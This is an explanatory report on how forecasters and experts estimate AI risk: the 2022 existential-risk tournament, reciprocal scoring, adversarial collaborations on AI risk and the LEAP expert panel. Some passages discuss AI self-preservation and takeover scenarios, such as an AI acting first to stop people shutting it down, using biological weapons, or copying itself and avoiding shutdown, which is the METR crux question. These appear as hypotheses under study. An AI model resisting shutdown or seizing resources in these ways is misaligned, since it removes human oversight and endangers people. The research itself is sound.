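The analysts who re-fitted METR's curve had a dataset, but no dataset can show how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity this century, so any estimate has to rely on people's judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, collected such estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, and tried to change one another's minds.

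The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions such as who will win a foreign election, and 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two totals. But the accompanying table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI risk, so there cannot have been only 80.

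Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words. Only the first stage had the independence required in a many-analyst study, while the later stages were closer to a Delphi study.

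Participants forecast the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

### What the two groups predicted

Under the tournament's definitions, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar reports these final medians:

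| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction.

The experts were gloomier about some risks, but both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid. Karger thinks they agreed because there is a historical base rate. They may also have looked up the same published estimates.

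The groups were fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive. For a system with a long list of capabilities, the experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The agreement on timing also depended on the definition of advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070.

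The same survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament did, but different expectations about when AGI arrives seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

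Much of the argument was about what an AI would have to do to kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants who were more worried replied that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it could use biological weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once.

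Despite their differences, the groups largely agreed on priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, according to Morris, who wrote up the lessons with the institute. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups together.

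Before participants saw each other's forecasts, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate.

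Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. Its statistical significance depends on treating the forecasts as independent, which is hard to defend after months of discussion. News about AI safety may also have reassured the experts. Dropout complicates the result too, because 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end. The final AI extinction median covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it probably includes old forecasts from people who had left. If so, it understates how far the remaining experts moved.

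Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for support for what they already believed, knowing that nobody would soon embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried others were. The long-range pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would give ordinary forecasts for the next three years. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way.

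Several participants blamed the format in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics and had wanted live calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger acknowledges that nobody steered the discussions towards the points in dispute. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would dismiss them as one man's opinion, and the discussion would make no further progress. The institute later tried a more structured format with 22 participants, described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

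### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Organisers cannot pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, because nobody will know the answers for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed instead dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the other group's members are competent and careful, the best way to predict their median is to work out the right answer.

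Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can lead them all to settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling, and nobody would gain by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win.

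Karger and Monrad's team also give a small model of the method. A forecaster receives a noisy estimate of the true value θ and submits a forecast f. She loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, because she cares about it, and π(f − f̄)² for missing the other forecasters' average f̄, because the prize depends on it. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best forecast:

f = (α × her expectation of θ + π × her expectation of f̄) / (α + π)

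The model assumes that everyone's estimate is right on average. A forecaster's own estimate is then her best guess of both the truth and what others will say, so she reports it honestly. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the prizes would not change, so reciprocal scoring cannot detect a shared error, though it can reward effort.

In June 2021 the same researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have known answers. They had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The accuracy group competed for prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group competed for prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third group entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. On a standardised scale where lower means more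 accurate, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked almost as well as ordinary scoring over less than four weeks, but this is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

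The tournament used a modified version of reciprocal scoring. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants who thought the others were wrong could therefore say so without losing money. But the reciprocal score depended only on the predictions about other people, so it didn't directly reward participants for making their own forecasts carefully.

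Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to forecast less risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, only five people, gave a median 0.24% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.088% and 0.38%.

Hadshar gives a reason to be cautious about treating the lower forecasts as more trustworthy. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. People may also assume that others think as they do. Someone who put extinction at 0.3% and expected everyone to agree would, without any special insight, have almost matched the superforecasters' median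 and missed the experts' by less than three percentage points, while someone at 20% who did the same would have missed both medians badly.

### Objections to the sample

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because the effective altruism movement has long treated AI risk as a priority, the experts' higher estimates may partly reflect who signed up. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an expert. The high dropout rate among experts is consistent with this.

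Karger replies that selection could have biased the results in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the most sceptical superforecasters may be missing too. He is less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates resemble those in earlier studies. But those studies may have attracted the same kind of people, so the resemblance offers limited reassurance.

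Critics also suspect that the tournament's materials influenced the answers. The background document on AI risk listed earlier estimates, several of them exactly 5%, and the experts' initial median was 6%. But the superforecasters had the same document and began at 0.5%. The answer format may also matter, because members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to have less effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.

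Participants gave mixed accounts of the incentives. One said they stayed to the end partly for the money, while another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. The persuasion prizes may also have been flawed, because teammates chose the winners and an argument that pleased people who already agreed could do as well as one that changed minds.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

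| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A 21% forecast for something that then happens is not in itself a mistake, because about one in five events given that probability should happen. But both groups gave all four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and superforecasters gave three of them less than 10%. Language models progressing faster than participants expected probably explains all four failures, so they are not separate.

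Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected more technological change than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

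Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

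Most of the errors on AI progress were underestimates. The two groups' forecasts for an Olympiad gold medal were 2.3% and 8.6%, so any weighted average of them would also have made it look unlikely. Karger warns that the true risk of extinction may likewise lie outside the range between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. Both groups could be too low, as they were on AI benchmarks, or too high, because people handle tiny probabilities badly.

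The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk, so the benchmark results do not show that the more worried participants are right about extinction. This was a weak test, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction had often given similar short-range forecasts, and the outcomes could not show which side was more accurate. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start.

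More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

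## Adversarial collaborations between people who disagree about AI risk

The tournament gave people months to argue, but nobody steered them towards the points in dispute. An adversarial collaboration deliberately focuses participants on those points. Each side first has to show that it can describe the other's position fairly, and the two sides agree in advance what evidence should change their minds.

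Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely adopt their opponents' view completely. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's claim held.

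### A test of two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) shows what agreed tests can and cannot settle. This large neuroscience collaboration compared two theories that link consciousness to different parts of the brain. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a network at the back. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that the brain becomes conscious of something by broadcasting it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed on predictions and pass/fail criteria. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

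Both theories passed some tests and failed others. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst did not occur. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but they did not.

The neutral researchers declined to name a winner, and each side wrote its own interpretation. Supporters of workspace theory have also published a separate reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. The missing synchronisation may partly reflect thin coverage of the early visual areas, which had only 12 of the electrodes used to test it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Either side could also revise its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keep the mathematical core of its theory. *Protocol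 for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans to test both theories again in monkeys and mice.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

No experiment can test a forecast about AI in 2100, so participants in a collaboration on AI risk have to look for earlier events that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

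The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The organisers chose them for the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to cooperate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

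Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each person summarised the other's view, then the two looked for possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the risk. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four.

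The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
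| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' forecasts moved in no clear direction. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the discussions were not the main reason. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk that spring, after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the project, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall came from the debate.

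The gap remained when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### Scoring a crux

An event is a poor crux for someone who is sure it will not happen, even if it would change their mind completely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question by how much people should expect its answer to change their beliefs, weighting each possible change by its probability.

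The score for one person is called the value of information. Let p be a person's probability of catastrophe. Their uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. Let c be the probability of the crux event, p₁ the person's forecast of catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ the forecast if it does not. Then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

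For example, a person might put the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Learning whether it happened would remove only about 2% of their uncertainty about the risk, which was typical of the concerned group's highest-ranked questions.

The score can only be so large if a forecaster's beliefs are consistent. Today's forecast must equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, p₁ and p₀, weighted by their probabilities: c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀. The organisers used this rule to calculate p₀. It also means that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

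A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is

(a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where the odds of a are a / (1 − a). In an ideal case, a sceptic at 1% and a worried person at 40% would agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not. They would differ only about whether the growth will happen, and by 2030 they would know.

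The best real question fell far short of this. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this question was the strongest source of expected agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases the organisers gave them.

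| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two outcomes, the organisers combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the METR finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

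0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

or about one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale in the formula, the reduction is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues also express it as 1.2 points, which is 5.35% of 22.7.

If METR found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change, so the gap between them would grow by more than seven points. They are expected to move closer overall because the likelier outcome is that years pass without the abilities appearing and Yael becomes a little less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to the finding than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance.

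Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the organisers did not ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once. We therefore can't estimate their combined effect by multiplying the 5% by the number of good questions.

### What would and would not change minds

The most informative short-range question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would, by 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in alignment (making AI behave as people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence than to simply defer to their peers.

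Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would probably increase the disagreement between the groups. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would ignore the result. Concerned participants would become much less worried if the researchers changed their minds, but they thought this unlikely, and they would become somewhat more worried if it didn't happen.

Other popular topics in the AI debate mattered little. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030 or if the government required testing of AI systems before release. Some of these questions may have had little effect because of their wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, but neither would learn anything from four published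 demonstrations of such behavior, which some participants already expected.

Participants disagreed about the probability of world economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070, and about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as proof that people had learned to control it.

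### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Many sceptics also found their own estimates of the danger alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

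| Chance of at least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The figures are medians, so the rows need not add up to the total.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

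The similar totals overstate the agreement, because the list mixes extinction with misery that humanity could survive. For example, sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% among concerned participants. The date on which AI takes over is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having taken over if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or slowly merged with machines.

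### Four explanations for the gap

One of the four explanations the organisers tested was that the two sides had not understood each other, as some critics of the tournament suspected. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their accounts of the opposing case largely matched what its supporters wrote. The organisers call this moderate evidence against the explanation. It isn't stronger because they judged the match themselves, some participants still felt misunderstood, and listing someone's arguments is easier than seeing why that person finds them convincing.

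The groups had different expectations about the years to 2030, but these explained little of the gap. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, for instance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%, but learning the answers to such questions would leave most of the disagreement about 2100 in place. There was better evidence that the gap came from longer-term differences over how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

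The Forecasting Research Institute also describes differences in outlook underlying these disagreements, though it did not test them separately. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that extinctions often followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. These starting points help explain why sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in practice, and why a theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

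Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, though, as with the tournament, accuracy on them may reveal little about 2100.

### A joint statement by two opposing camps

Two widely read essays from April 2025 came to represent the two sides of the same dispute. *AI 2027* described how AI could soon automate AI research and become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement of what they agreed on, which the others revised until it represented their views.

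The collaboration produced *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top human performers can, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the paper's eleven shared claims and the remaining differences.

| Both camps accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true shortly before strong AGI arrives |
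| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not; the others expect the need for real-world feedback to slow progress |
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then | Whether such failures will last five to ten years or much longer |
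| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will soon matter more than any earlier technology |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people need other safeguards too | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
| Today's AI must not run critical systems by itself | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers are beneficial | None stated |
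| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid leap in AI capability would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would produce such a leap |

Some of this agreement was easier to reach than it looks because of how the forecasts were worded. Several are little more than statements that an event is possible, which someone who gives it a 10% chance and someone who gives it 90% can both accept. The agreement on 2029 was also narrow. The three *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, so Kokotajlo gave it nearly even odds of arriving by about the end of the period. Kapoor and colleagues also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That now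 looks wrong, at least for mathematics, where AI systems settled major open problems in 2026.

The exercise did not resolve the main disagreement, which the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, identifies as whether AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, with results that overturn every estimate of what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent this, though they say they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if it happens. A guide to their position in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

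The shared policies also do not go as far as slowing AI down. A July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, written by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### What small, hand-picked groups can show

The 22 participants were chosen for their opposing views, so their estimates cannot show what AI researchers as a whole believe. The organisers created the gap between the medians by recruiting one group with estimates below 1% and another whose estimates were expected to be above 10%. Most sceptics were generalist forecasters, while the concerned participants mainly came from AI safety and related research, so the project provides little evidence about disagreements among AI researchers. The joint statement represents even fewer people, all of whom were willing to work with their critics.

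The usual reply is that these projects aim to find where people disagree, and that measuring how common each view is requires a different design, such as large expert panels that answer the same questions repeatedly. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately kept their groups small to get more time and effort from each person.

This reply is convincing for some of the findings. A few cases are enough to show that informed people can spend weeks on each other's arguments and still differ more than a hundredfold. The ranking of cruxes is less secure, because it depends on the medians of 11 people, and most of their forecasts took about ten minutes each. Once the organisers allowed for chance, only a few questions kept their places in the ranking. People within a group also reacted differently. Some concerned participants would be reassured if METR found the dangerous abilities, because it would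 mean that safety tests were working. Asking a larger group could show whether the METR question divides people elsewhere in the same way, and its members would not need 80 hours each to answer it.

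## Expert panels that repeat the same questions about AI

A large panel that answers questions regularly for years can show how common a view is and whether it lasts, which a small adversarial collaboration cannot. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research. The organisers looked for people a government would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel receives a new survey, called a wave, every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44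 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

For each forecasting question, the organisers state in advance how they will determine the answer and tie part of panelists' pay to accuracy. No outside source can settle some questions, such as whether AGI exists, so panelists predict what the panel itself will say when the question is due to be resolved.

Few of the people on the organisers' lists took part. In the industry group, 57 of 1,640 completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the participants resemble the people they had set out to reach, and the main results did not change. But reweighting corrects only for recorded characteristics, and an unusual interest in AI's future is probably not one of them.

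### Half disagreement, half doubt

On most numerical questions, panelists give a range as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues used these ranges to estimate each person's full distribution and then pooled them. Across all these questions, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

If every expert accepted the same central forecast but remained as uncertain as before, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall by only about 30%, because 49% of the variance would remain (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7).

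Experts can still disagree widely. A quarter of them predicted that AI-discovered drugs will bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%.

An expert's profession poorly predicts these differences. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar median forecasts, and the gaps between them were rarely statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction in the tournament, but most of LEAP's early questions were about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it.

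### The same question after nine months

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the average weighted by those probabilities is that person's expected level.

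| | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

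A tolerance of one point is generous, since someone who first compared AI to credit cards and later to electricity would count as stable. Even so, about a quarter of the panelists moved by more than one point in nine months on a question about 2040. Roughly 40 people went up and 29 went down, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance. Because these moves largely cancelled out, the group's average was much steadier than the individual answers. Some of the individual movement may also be noise, because the levels are vague and people might not give the same answer twice in one week.

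The shift looks larger when measured by the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved up one level, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

Superforecasters also moved closer to experts, and the gap between their averages fell from 0.36 points to 0.17. Both groups had followed the same nine months of AI news. They could read LEAP's published results between waves, so their later answers are less independent than their first.

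In the same wave, LEAP asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Other definitions can give very different dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

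The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the median probability that it does (0.8) by the 0.5 probability of arrival by 2050 if it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall probability would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the median expert's conditional probability reaches 75%.

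### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but early results show that the panel has been too cautious on measures of AI capability.

When Wave 8 opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This raised the record by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

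Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' median now looks late, because the horizon would reach eight hours about five months after the Mythos result if it doubled every 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is for 50% success, so it does not show that the 80% horizon has already reached eight hours. On curves with slopes between 0.6 and 0.9, it corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 3 to 6 hours.

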